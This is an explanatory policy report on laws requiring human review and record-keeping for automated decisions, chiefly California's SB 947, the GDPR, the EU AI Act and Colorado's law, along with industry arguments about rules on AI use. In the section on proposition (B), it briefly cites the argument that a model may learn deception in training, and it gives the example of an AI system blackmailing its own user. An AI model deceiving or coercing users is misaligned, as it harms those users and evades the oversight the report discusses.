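# Mandatory review and traceability rules for AI: can they limit harmful use without slowing capability development?

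## What are interface-level rules, and what is claimed for them?

An interface-level rule is a legal requirement that applies when an AI system interacts with people or acts on the world, not when its developer trains it. Two common forms are requiring a person to review the system's output and requiring records that let others trace what it did. Supporters claim that such rules reduce harmful uses of AI while leaving the technology free to improve.

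From July 1, 2027, for example, a new California law will forbid employers to dismiss a worker solely on the recommendation of software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. Its text, reproduced on the bill-tracking page GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires an employer that relies primarily on such software to direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other material, such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. Suppose the software reads timecards, flags an employee for chronic absenteeism and recommends dismissing her. In the version of this example in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, the reviewer checks the file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer may not use the output against her.

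This kind of software is already common. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one automated management tool in place, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. The software also makes mistakes that a person with the facts could spot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, so some drivers wrongly lost a bonus.

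SB 947 requires *review before effect*: a person examines the output before anyone acts on it. A legislature could instead mandate *review on request*, under which the decision takes effect at once and a person reviews it only if someone asks. Review before effect takes work for every decision, including the correct ones, while review on request takes work only for disputed decisions. However, review on request protects only people who know that software was involved and have the time and nerve to object. SB 947 does not give a dismissed employee a second review, but she does get a written notice, the contact details of a human who can tell her more and, if she asks, a description of her own data that the software used.

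A *traceability rule* is a duty to keep or attach records (logs, labels, identifiers) that show what an AI system did and who is answerable for it. SB 947 has a limited version, requiring the notice to disclose that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. According to the Assembly committee, the June 2026 version of the bill would have gone further by letting workers obtain a copy of the data going back twelve months, the software's specific output, and the vendor's name. The final text requires only a "meaningful, objective description" of the data. Employees can check the reviewer's work much more easily with the data and output than with a description.

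SB 947 puts its duties on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Other rules of this kind put them on the *developer*, the company that builds the system (EU law says "provider"). For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to enable watermarks and other marks of a file's origin (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The developer must do the engineering needed to inform people who later come across the file.

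"Interface-level" is not a settled term. Most writers say "use-based" or refer to the "application layer". In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault, who writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses "application layer" to mean the browsers and websites that people deal with directly, as opposed to the technical protocols underneath. Other writers divide the field differently. Curl and Rozenshtein sort rules by which of seven kinds of actor they bind, from chip manufacturers to end users. *Traccia* (2026), a paper on software for AI governance, uses four levels: model, pipeline, runtime and compliance.

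### Four things a rule can target

The most useful division of AI rules for this report comes from Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in May 2024, separates rules on the model, rules on its use and rules on conduct. A year later, he and a co-author argued for another kind, rules on the company.

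Model-based regulation applies when an AI model has some technical property. Ball's example was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and an amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Developers of such models would have had to submit plans for testing against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Whether the bill applied did not depend on what a customer later did with the model.

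Rules on use regulate AI within a particular activity. Ball's example comes from a live demonstration of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which a researcher pointed his phone's camera at himself and asked the model to guess his emotional state. The European Union's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same request could be unlawful in a European office. California has since passed AB 1883, a similar ban for AI-powered workplace surveillance tools. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes it alongside SB 947. The dismissal rule is also a rule on use, because it applies when an employer has used software to reach a certain kind of decision.

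Ball preferred the conduct approach, which treats fraud the same whether it is committed with a language model or a typewriter. Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid software from reading a worker's face when a manager may lawfully do so. An article in Fortune (2026) argues similarly that everyone is capable of crime, yet no state locks everyone up as a precaution. The approach now has official backing in the United States, where the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything "lawful if performed without AI". That principle could put SB 947 in question, because the bill's duty to corroborate applies to employers who rely on software but not to those who rely on a hunch.

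Entity-based regulation targets the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, covering firms that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Those firms would be accountable for their security, staff vetting and internal use of models as well as for the products they release. California's SB 53, which has been enacted, includes duties of this type. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it gives frontier AI companies a way to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects whistleblowers.

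People who argue about "regulating use" often mean different things by it. The economist Samuel Hammond argued that rules on use tend to reach much further than rules on the technology, and Ball replied in a 2024 post that Hammond had confused use with conduct. But Ball's own example suggests that Hammond had a point about rules on use, since a ban on inferring emotions would affect every office with a chatbot. In an essay with "AI use" in its title, Perault mostly asks governments to enforce the laws they already have, which is the conduct approach.

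Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes more sharply between existing law, which prosecutors enforce after a wrong has occurred, and many use-based regimes, which impose duties beforehand. Mandatory review and traceability rules are of the second kind, and they bind employers whether or not their software makes mistakes. An argument that fraud law does not burden AI developers therefore doesn't establish the same for a duty to check every dismissal, which needs a separate argument.

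How much a use rule covers depends on how it defines the use. Several American laws and bills apply to *consequential decisions*, which are decisions on matters such as employment, credit, housing or health care. The term can be defined broadly. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025, covered anything with a material effect on a person's access to a job or service. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small firm that posts a vacancy on social media lets the platform's algorithm choose who sees it, and that under the bill's wording the firm might have had to write an impact assessment for the post. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. Newsom had vetoed a wider bill the year before that also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments.

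### The claim as two propositions

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), says that regulating AI in high-risk areas such as health care and criminal justice would secure "accountability for harmful use" while letting the technology keep advancing. The strong version of this claim has two parts.

- (A) The rule reduces harmful deployment of AI.
- (B) AI capabilities grow as fast as they would have grown without the rule.

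Howard's sentence is a weaker claim than saying that the rules limit harmful use or that they don't slow capability development. A court can hold a hospital accountable for a harm that nobody prevented, and a technology can keep advancing at half its former speed.

Proposition (A) should be judged by comparing the total harm with the rule to the total harm without it. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that restrictions on automated systems may hand decisions back to people, who have biases of their own. Harm could fall because a reviewer catches the mistaken absence flag. It could also fall because the employer finds that corroborating every flag costs more than the software saves, and stops using it. The legislators had the first outcome in mind. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, stressed in his statement to the Assembly committee that the bill "does not prohibit" such systems in the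 workplace.

Proposition (B) depends on how fast progress would have been without the law, which nobody can observe. Fast progress after a law takes effect does not establish (B), because progress might have been faster without it. We also can't infer much about one proposition from the truth of the other. A rule that every employer ignores would satisfy (B) but fail (A), so evidence that a rule barely slows progress is not clearly good news for its supporters.

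Slower *adoption* is different from slower *capability development*. Adoption is the spread of existing AI systems among firms, governments and people. Capability development is the research, training and related spending that make systems able to do more. An insurer that spends a year on paperwork before it lets software sort claims has slowed adoption, but the delay may not affect the laboratory training the next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding for the view that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology often come from its diffusion and not from the invention itself. If Ding is right, a use rule could still do serious economic damage even if (B) is true.

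Still, the two are connected, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect use rules to burden model development "in serious ways", partly because compliance costs put customers off. Proposition (B) could fail by four routes:

1. Lost revenue: customers who buy less AI leave developers with less money for research and training.
2. Lost data from use: fewer deployments give developers fewer examples of how their systems succeed and fail in practice, which they could have used to improve the next ones.
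3. Design duties passed back to developers: a rule meant for the point of use may require changes to the system itself, as with the AI Act's Article 14, which *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) quotes and under which developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.
4. Limits on AI used in AI research: if a review rule covers the systems that developers use to build better systems, research can go no faster than the reviewers.

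Lost revenue and lost data depend on what customers choose to do, so their size has to be measured and can't be determined from a statute. Design duties and limits on research use depend mostly on how legislators word the law. Limits on research use could already matter in practice, since Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that frontier developers were trying to automate large parts of their own research.

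All of this assumes that leaving capabilities alone is good, but some people think it is a defect. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centers, according to *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), an op-ed from Rep. Liccardo's office. The op-ed opposes him, arguing that a slowdown would let China write the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who do not want to slow the industry either, object to use rules for a different reason. They argue that a tendency to deceive, if a model has one, will have formed during training, and that users will generally have little ability to detect it. They give the example of an AI system that blackmails its own user. Requiring that user to review the system's output would do nothing about the blackmail. On this view, a rule can satisfy (B) simply because it does not apply to the stage at which the worst dangers arise.

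## What do current laws require of reviewers and record-keepers?

SB 947 is one of five sets of rules in the EU, California and Colorado that require a person to review certain automated decisions, organisations to keep records of them, or both. As of November 2026, only the oldest of the five review duties, in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had taken effect. The others take effect between January 2027 and August 2028, so nobody can judge their results yet.

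| Law | What triggers the duty | When a person reviews | Records | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based "solely" on automated processing | On request, under the main exceptions to a general ban | None required by Article 22 itself | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | May 25, 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Use of a "high-risk" system | When the overseer chooses to; for every match in remote biometric identification | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms) | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
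| California SB 947 | An employer "primarily relies" on software to discipline or dismiss | Before the employer uses the output | No retention period | $500 per violation, apart from court remedies | July 1, 2027 |
| California privacy agency's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | During the decision or on appeal, as ways to avoid some duties | Risk assessments | $2,500 per violation, $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments | January 1, 2027 |
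| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software "materially influences" a consequential decision | On request after an adverse outcome, if "commercially reasonable" | Compliance records, kept three years | $20,000 per violation | January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |

### A person in every decision, or a person who can intervene

Review before effect requires a person to check each decision first. A law can instead require only that someone be able to intervene while the system runs by itself. Suppose a company's software rejects 3,000 job applicants overnight. Under review before effect, the rejections wait until someone has read all 3,000 files. If the law requires only the ability to intervene, the rejections go out, and an overseer can stop the system or reverse a result if something looks wrong to her. This can take about as much work for 3,000 rejections as for 300, but no person will have looked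 at most applicants' files.

Article 22 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, so review is available on request. The article does not specify what training the reviewer needs or what the reviewer must examine.

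A firm whose clerk approves every result can argue that the rule does not apply because its decisions are not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The AI Act mostly uses the second arrangement. Its duties apply to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring and policing, while Annex I lists EU laws on products, such as medical devices and lifts, in which AI can serve as a safety component. The European Commission's *Article 14* (2026), the official text as amended, requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output,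 and stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements do not oblige the overseer to review any particular output.

Article 14 also deals with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Developers must supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of this tendency. The duty is fairly weak, because a warning in the manual and a training session might satisfy it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers agree with the system when it is wrong.

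The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two can include the person operating the system, according to the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, so the rule does not guarantee a reviewer from outside the team. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

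Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the task, and to give them the support they need. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must tell workers and their representatives when they use such a system in the workplace, and must inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. A related duty was relaxed in July 2026, and organisations must now "support the development of" AI literacy among their staff but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need to be competent under Article 26, but the Act sets no test of competence.

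### The AI Act's logs and its delayed start

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system poses a risk, and help developers and deployers monitor it in use. The law mostly doesn't specify what the logs must contain. Remote biometric identification is again the exception. Its logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

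Article 26, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Developers have a parallel duty for logs under their control.

Someone may want to see a log long after six months have passed. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, enforces the AI Act for some systems, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the law that amended the Act this July. It can order a company to retain data, but an order that arrives in month seven is of little use if the company has already deleted the logs.

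The same Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems. It moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 as the start date for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. It entered into force six days before the original Annex III date and did not change the wording of the articles on logging, oversight and deployers. According to the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the duties were postponed because the technical standards on how developers should comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to check compliance. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

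The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This less noticed provision may matter more than the delay. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could remain exempt for years in a private company, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For proposition (A), the law will therefore at first reach only part of the software in use. The exemption, rather than the review duty, also gives developers a reason to leave old products unchanged, which hinders product improvement, though probably only slightly.

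### The dismissed worker under SB 947

California's SB 947 may protect the employee whom timecard software flags for chronic absenteeism if her employer wants to dismiss her in August 2027. *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the law covers employers of every size but protects only employees, not contractors who work the same shifts. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The timecard software almost certainly counts, because the law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to assist or replace human discretion. It does not cover a plain database or calculator.

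What happens next depends on how heavily the employer relies on the flag:

1. If it relies solely on the software, the dismissal is unlawful.
2. If it relies "primarily" on the software, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision and must notify the employee.
3. If it relies on the software to a lesser degree, it has no duty to corroborate or notify.

The law does not define "primarily relies". National Law Review (2026) predicts that courts will have to settle the meaning, and Crowell & Moring had found no official guidance on it by late October 2026. A manager who reads the flag, recalls that the employee was late twice last month and signs the dismissal could plausibly claim to be in the third group.

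Suppose instead that the employer accepts that it relied primarily on the flag. It must then appoint a reviewer, but the text that GovBuddy reproduces requires only "a human". The reviewer needs no training, independence or power to overrule anyone, and she may be the same manager who wants the employee dismissed. She may check either the data behind the output or other material, such as the personnel file. The timecards will confirm that the employee was absent. Only the personnel file shows that the absence was protected leave, and the law does not require the reviewer to open it. Crowell & Moring advise that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the statute and that a human must "genuinely" corroborate the decision. Courts may come to read the statute that way, but the word "genuinely" is the firm's own. A version of the bill from earlier in 2026, summarised in a California Legislature analysis,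 required an "independent investigation", but the final text does not.

Even if the reviewer discovers the employee's leave, the employer can still dismiss her on other evidence, because the law restricts only the use of the software's output. If the reviewer corroborates the flag, the dismissal goes ahead, and the employee receives the written notice when she is told. She can ask for a description of her data, but the law sets no deadline for it.

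The worker can then complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who may investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or sue. Public prosecutors can sue too. National Law Review interprets the law as giving employees no standalone right to sue, but predicts that some will try through the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers pursue labour-code penalties for themselves and their colleagues. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for one dismissal but could be large for an employer that dismisses thousands of people this way. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

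The strongest part of the law may be its rule on proof. Once someone shows that the employer used such software in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it complied. SB 947 sets no period for keeping records, but an employer with no record of the review will struggle to prove that it took place, so Crowell & Moring advise employers to document it. The clause that shifts the burden refers at first to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" (deactivation usually means cutting off a gig worker's account) and only later to "termination", so an employer might argue that the burden never shifts in an ordinary dismissal. The rest of the clause counts against that reading, but lawyers may still dispute the point.

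A more serious difficulty is that the employee has to find out that software was involved. The employer must notify her only if it relied primarily on the software, and the employer is the first to judge whether it did. An employer that places itself in the third group sends no notice, so she may see no reason to complain.

### California's privacy rules

A second set of California rules, from the state's privacy agency, applies to many of the same employers. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a legal summary published on November 10, says businesses must bring their existing systems into compliance by January 1, 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in employment, housing, education, financial services and health care when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person understands and evaluates the output, considers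 other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

The agency does not require every business to appoint a human reviewer, but appointing one can exempt a business from other obligations. If the reviewer meets the test, the business has not substantially replaced human judgement, so the duties on automated decisions do not apply. A business without such a reviewer generally has to let people opt out of the automated process, but it can avoid some of the opt-out duties by offering an appeal to a qualified human. Narrower exceptions apply to certain hiring decisions.

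Complying with SB 947 does not satisfy the privacy rules. The reviewer who only rereads the timecards might pass under SB 947, but she would have trouble showing that she had considered other relevant information. Her review could then fail to count as human involvement under the privacy rules.

### Colorado's reviewer, and who can enforce the law

Colorado's law provides for review after the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. People who receive an adverse outcome must get a plain-language account of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. They can then ask the deployer how to correct wrong data, and they can have a person reconsider the decision. The law replaced an earlier Colorado act that,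 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), had relied on duties of care and risk assessments.

The bill describes the reviewer in far more detail than SB 947 does. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must be trained to conduct the review. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. Developers must give deployers instructions for this review, but need not give them source code or model weights.

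However, the deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill doesn't define that phrase, and an employer that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could argue that reconsidering even a tenth of them is unreasonable. Under rules that the Colorado Department of Law proposed on August 11, 2026, an employer refusing a review would have to prove with specific evidence that the review was not commercially reasonable, according to Duane Morris (2026), a law firm that advises employers. The relevant factors include the size of the harm, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review and the employer's capacity. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the rules would presume that review is reasonable.

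The proposed rules would also require, whenever feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. She could not use automated decision-making technology in her review, and her employer would have to protect her from retaliation. She would have 45 days to finish, and where possible the employer would suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime, which would bring Colorado closer to review before a decision takes effect.

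The statute requires deployers to keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, for three years after the decision. It suggests version numbers and changelogs, which would identify the software but not show what the reviewer did. Under the proposed rules, each review would leave a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, whether she overrode the output, and her written reasons. An investigator could use such records to find a reviewer who confirmed 400 decisions in an afternoon. SB 947 requires no records of this kind. The AI Act requires something similar only for biometric matches, where the logs must identify who verified them.

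For now, no one can enforce these duties. Only the attorney general may enforce the law, and the bill creates no private right to sue. In April 2026 the US Department of Justice joined a federal lawsuit against Colorado's earlier act, and on April 27 the court entered an agreed order that also covers the replacement. According to Legal 500, the order bars the attorney general from investigating or prosecuting any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The plaintiff has 28 days from the adoption of Colorado's final rules to make that request. If the state adopted them on January 1, 2027, the request would be due by January 29, and the ruling would come later. Deployers would still have legal duties throughout that period, but the attorney general could not pursue violations from it even after enforcement began. Other laws, including those against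 discrimination, would still apply.

Even without the order, enforcement would probably be light at first. The attorney general must allow 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 to implement the law in its first fiscal year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee.

### How much reliance is enough?

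The five sets of rules also differ in how much influence software must have before they apply. For example, an employer might rank its staff on five equally weighted factors, including a productivity score from an AI system, before a manager decides whom to dismiss. The GDPR's ban would probably not apply, since the decision is not based solely on automated processing. SB 947's duty to corroborate would probably not apply either, because a factor with a fifth of the weight is hard to describe as the primary one. The privacy agency's rules would not apply if the manager really considered the other factors. Colorado's law would apply whenever the score changed the outcome. The AI Act would generally apply too, because its coverage depends mainly on what the system is for, and it lists dismissal among the high-risk uses.

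A high threshold spares employers work on minor tools, but it is easy to avoid. An employer near the line can escape the duty by adding a factor to the ranking or a signature to the form, even if the software still determines who is let go. A low threshold is harder to avoid, but it covers a great many decisions in which the software did little or no harm.

### How common use rules are in American states

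These laws are part of a wider pattern. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, found that roughly three-quarters of the bills it examined target downstream uses instead of the design or development of models. The center's summary does not give the number of bills. The sample mixes proposals with enacted laws, so the figure describes what state legislators are trying to do better than it describes the law in force. The category also includes measures against fraud, impersonation and election manipulation, many of which would be conduct rules in Dean Ball's scheme, so the share of bills that require human review or records must be smaller.

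The center also warns that a bill's label can mislead. It gives the example of a fraud law that makes model developers jointly liable for what users do with their models. Such a law nominally regulates use, but it pushes developers to change how they build. The AI Act explicitly regulates how developers build, by requiring them to include the stop button and the logs in the product. SB 947, by contrast, imposes no requirements on developers.

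Colorado's law falls between the two. Developers must document their systems and tell deployers about material updates, but only if they marketed, configured or sold the system for consequential decisions. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions or makes recommendations is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. A company may therefore be able to keep its chatbot outside the law just by adding that ban to its policy and not advertising the chatbot for those uses.

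## What has industry argued about rules on AI use?

Several technology investors and founders have argued that governments should regulate the use of AI but not its development. When legislators have proposed rules on use, trade associations have opposed some of the most prominent ones as too broad and too expensive. The investors and founders mostly fund or develop AI, while the associations also represent grocers, hospitals and builders, who would have to comply with the rules.

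### The case for leaving development free

Perault compares AI to a hammer. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no separate rules govern how manufacturers make hammers. He argues that American lawmakers treated the internet the same way. They did not regulate its underlying protocols, such as TCP/IP for networking, HTTP for websites and SMTP for email. Developers could build what they liked on these protocols, but were liable if they used what they built to break the law.

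Perault also argues that rules on development would hurt start-ups. A start-up already struggling to pay for computing power and skilled staff can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, as a large company can, so customers may have only a few large companies to choose from. He adds that such rules don't protect consumers directly, because a fraudster who uses AI is equally liable whether or not the model's developer has filed paperwork.

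Jeremy Howard argued in 2024, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, that the creator of a general-purpose model can't ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can. If the law held creators liable for that harm, he said, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools.

Ion Stoica (2026) argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that testing before release can't predict how a system will behave, because a regulator certifying it in advance would have to foresee every task, setting and tool, including tools not yet invented. Stoica is a computer scientist who teaches at Berkeley and is a co-founder and the executive chairman of several companies, including Databricks. He would rather have independent assessors monitor systems after deployment.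 Obligations would grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and companies that monitor their systems and disclose incidents in good faith would get some legal protection.

None of these arguments clearly supports mandatory human review. Perault mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws, with technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. He accepts new laws if there is evidence of the risk they address and if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, including any harm to competition. A duty to check every software-led dismissal might meet those conditions, but he doesn't say it would.

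Stoica comes closer to endorsing a traceability rule, since continuously assessing a deployed system requires some record of what it did. However, he also wants regulation to cover only conduct that would be illegal for a human. SB 947 seems to go further than he would like, because a manager who dismisses someone on a hunch has no duty to appoint a second reviewer. He criticises the EU AI Act for focusing on tests before release, although the Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended use. A developer who has to certify a product will still experience these use-based rules as rules on development.

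The hammer comparison also ignores that liability works much better when someone can discover the harmful conduct, which review and record-keeping rules are meant to make easier. The victim of a hammer attack usually knows what happened, but a dismissed employee may not know that software was involved. Existing employment law may already forbid her dismissal, but she will have trouble using it without that knowledge.

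### Which tools and decisions count?

Critics of actual rules on AI use complain most about definitions. In September 2025, before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, the predecessor of SB 947, business groups sent him a series of letters. The Bay Area Council's *SB 7* (2025) objected that the bill would regulate HR software, spreadsheet models and basic analytics that employers had used for decades, even where a human was already in control.

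A larger coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), pointed out in *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025) that the bill covered any tool that merely "assists" with a decision, and that it defined employment-related decisions to include every aspect of employment. Simple scheduling software would therefore count. The coalition predicted that employers would send so many notices that the notices would become much less useful.

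Ball and Ramakrishnan, policy scholars rather than industry representatives, made the most detailed version of this objection in their analysis of Texas's HB 1709. The bill required developers, distributors and many business users of AI to write risk management plans and "algorithmic impact assessments", which describe the effects a system might have. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework.

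The bill defined a decision broadly enough to cover many of the smaller choices leading to a final one, so even a job advert on social media could have triggered an assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer who drafted the job description with a language model might also have needed an assessment, if the model meaningfully changed the text. A judge might have rejected such a reading as absurd, but employers would have had to rely on a judge doing so.

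Ball and Ramakrishnan's job-advert example involves a small business, but by their own account the bill did not apply to business users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The example therefore works better for a larger employer. They also concede that plans and assessments could be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans or an insurer uses it to decide on health claims. They object mainly to applying the same duties to a general-purpose system, which an office may use for hundreds of minor tasks.

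HB 1709 supports Samuel Hammond's warning, discussed in Hyperdimensional, about how far rules on use can reach. It is less relevant to mandatory human review, because the paperwork that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise consisted of plans and assessments. A review rule with a narrow trigger can avoid the problem. For example, SB 947 does not require anyone to corroborate a job advert.

The same reply works fairly well for spreadsheets and scheduling software. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that SB 947's definition of covered software could still include attendance analytics, performance trackers and customer-rating systems. But an employer can run such software without having to provide a review, as long as it doesn't rely primarily on the output to discipline or dismiss someone. Dismissing someone is a serious decision even when a simple spreadsheet formula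 determines it. People who want to regulate uses instead of technologies should find this reply hard to reject, because it is based on what the employer does with the software.

### Costs to employers

Small firms are the usual example in arguments about cost. Another California bill, AB 1018, would have set rules for consequential decisions in employment, health care and other fields. In a letter on the bill, an industry coalition that included the technology association TechNet (2025) said that businesses with 100 employees or fewer "must be exempted". The coalition feared a "de-facto restraint on technology under the guise of an impact assessment bill".

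CalChamber's letter on SB 7 described a problem with the bill's proposed requirement that employers tell workers who created the software and which parameters could affect its output. A small business that buys a scheduling package may not know, and its vendor may refuse to say because the information is proprietary. According to a California Legislature analysis, the Assembly had removed the duties that SB 7 originally placed on software vendors and applied the whole bill to employers. The change spared developers, as Perault would want, but left employers responsible for disclosing facts that only the developers might have.

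CalChamber (2025) published an estimate, prepared for an affiliated foundation, that SB 7 would cost at least $524 million a year and possibly more than $1 billion. Most of this was for extra human resources staff to handle workers' requests and appeals, including appeals about promotions and bonuses. The estimate assumed that 2% of workers would ask to see the data about them.

California has about 18 million payroll jobs, so 2% would be around 360,000 requests. If those requests accounted for the entire lower figure, each would cost about $1,450, enough to pay for several days of an HR officer's time. That is at least consistent with the CalChamber coalition's claim that answering a request would probably take dozens of hours. But these estimates come from an opponent of the bill, and the time and cost would be much lower if software vendors built a button that exports a worker's data.

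The estimate is of little use for judging SB 947, which doesn't cover promotions or bonuses and gives workers much weaker rights to their data. Small firms did not get their exemption. A restaurant with six employees has the same duties as a supermarket chain, but it probably dismisses very few workers by relying primarily on software.

Businesses that operate in several states must also learn different rules. Perault mentions "complicated, and sometimes competing, legal frameworks" as a burden on start-ups that build models. The complaint is weaker against rules on use. A national employer can follow a different dismissal procedure in each state, as it already does for wages and leave, whereas a developer facing incompatible state requirements on a model may have to change the model or leave one of the states. This difference largely disappears when use rules include design duties, because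 the developer then has to build a product that complies with every state's rules.

California's legislators partly addressed the overlap within their own state. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, an employer that gives the notices required by SB 947 doesn't have to follow substantially similar notice rules in other state laws. But the privacy agency's rules still apply, and cities and counties may pass stricter ordinances.

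### Does review defeat the purpose of automation?

An employer may reasonably question the value of software if a person has to check what it did. CalChamber's coalition also objected to the harm that delay could cause. It argued that SB 7 would have required a company to investigate before ending a contractor's contract, even when someone alleged unsafe behaviour. In one of its examples, software at a small company detects an IT contractor improperly interfering with customer accounts. In the other, a customer reports through a company's platform that a contractor behaved inappropriately.

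These are the strongest cases against requiring review before a decision takes effect, since the delay itself could hurt someone. The company could separate the emergency measure from the final decision by blocking the contractor's access at once and investigating before dismissing him. SB 947 makes this a little easier by excluding identity and access management tools from its definition of covered software. It leaves unclear whether a temporary suspension counts as discipline, so an employer who suspends someone because of a software alert might still have to conduct a review.

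In ordinary cases, review removes less of the benefit than the objection suggests. Suppose software scans 10,000 timecards and flags 40 employees, and the employer wants to discipline five of them. A reviewer has to look at five cases, and the software has still saved someone from reading the other timecards. The saving would mostly disappear if every output led to a decision that needed review, as with software that rejects job applicants, but SB 947 doesn't cover those rejections.

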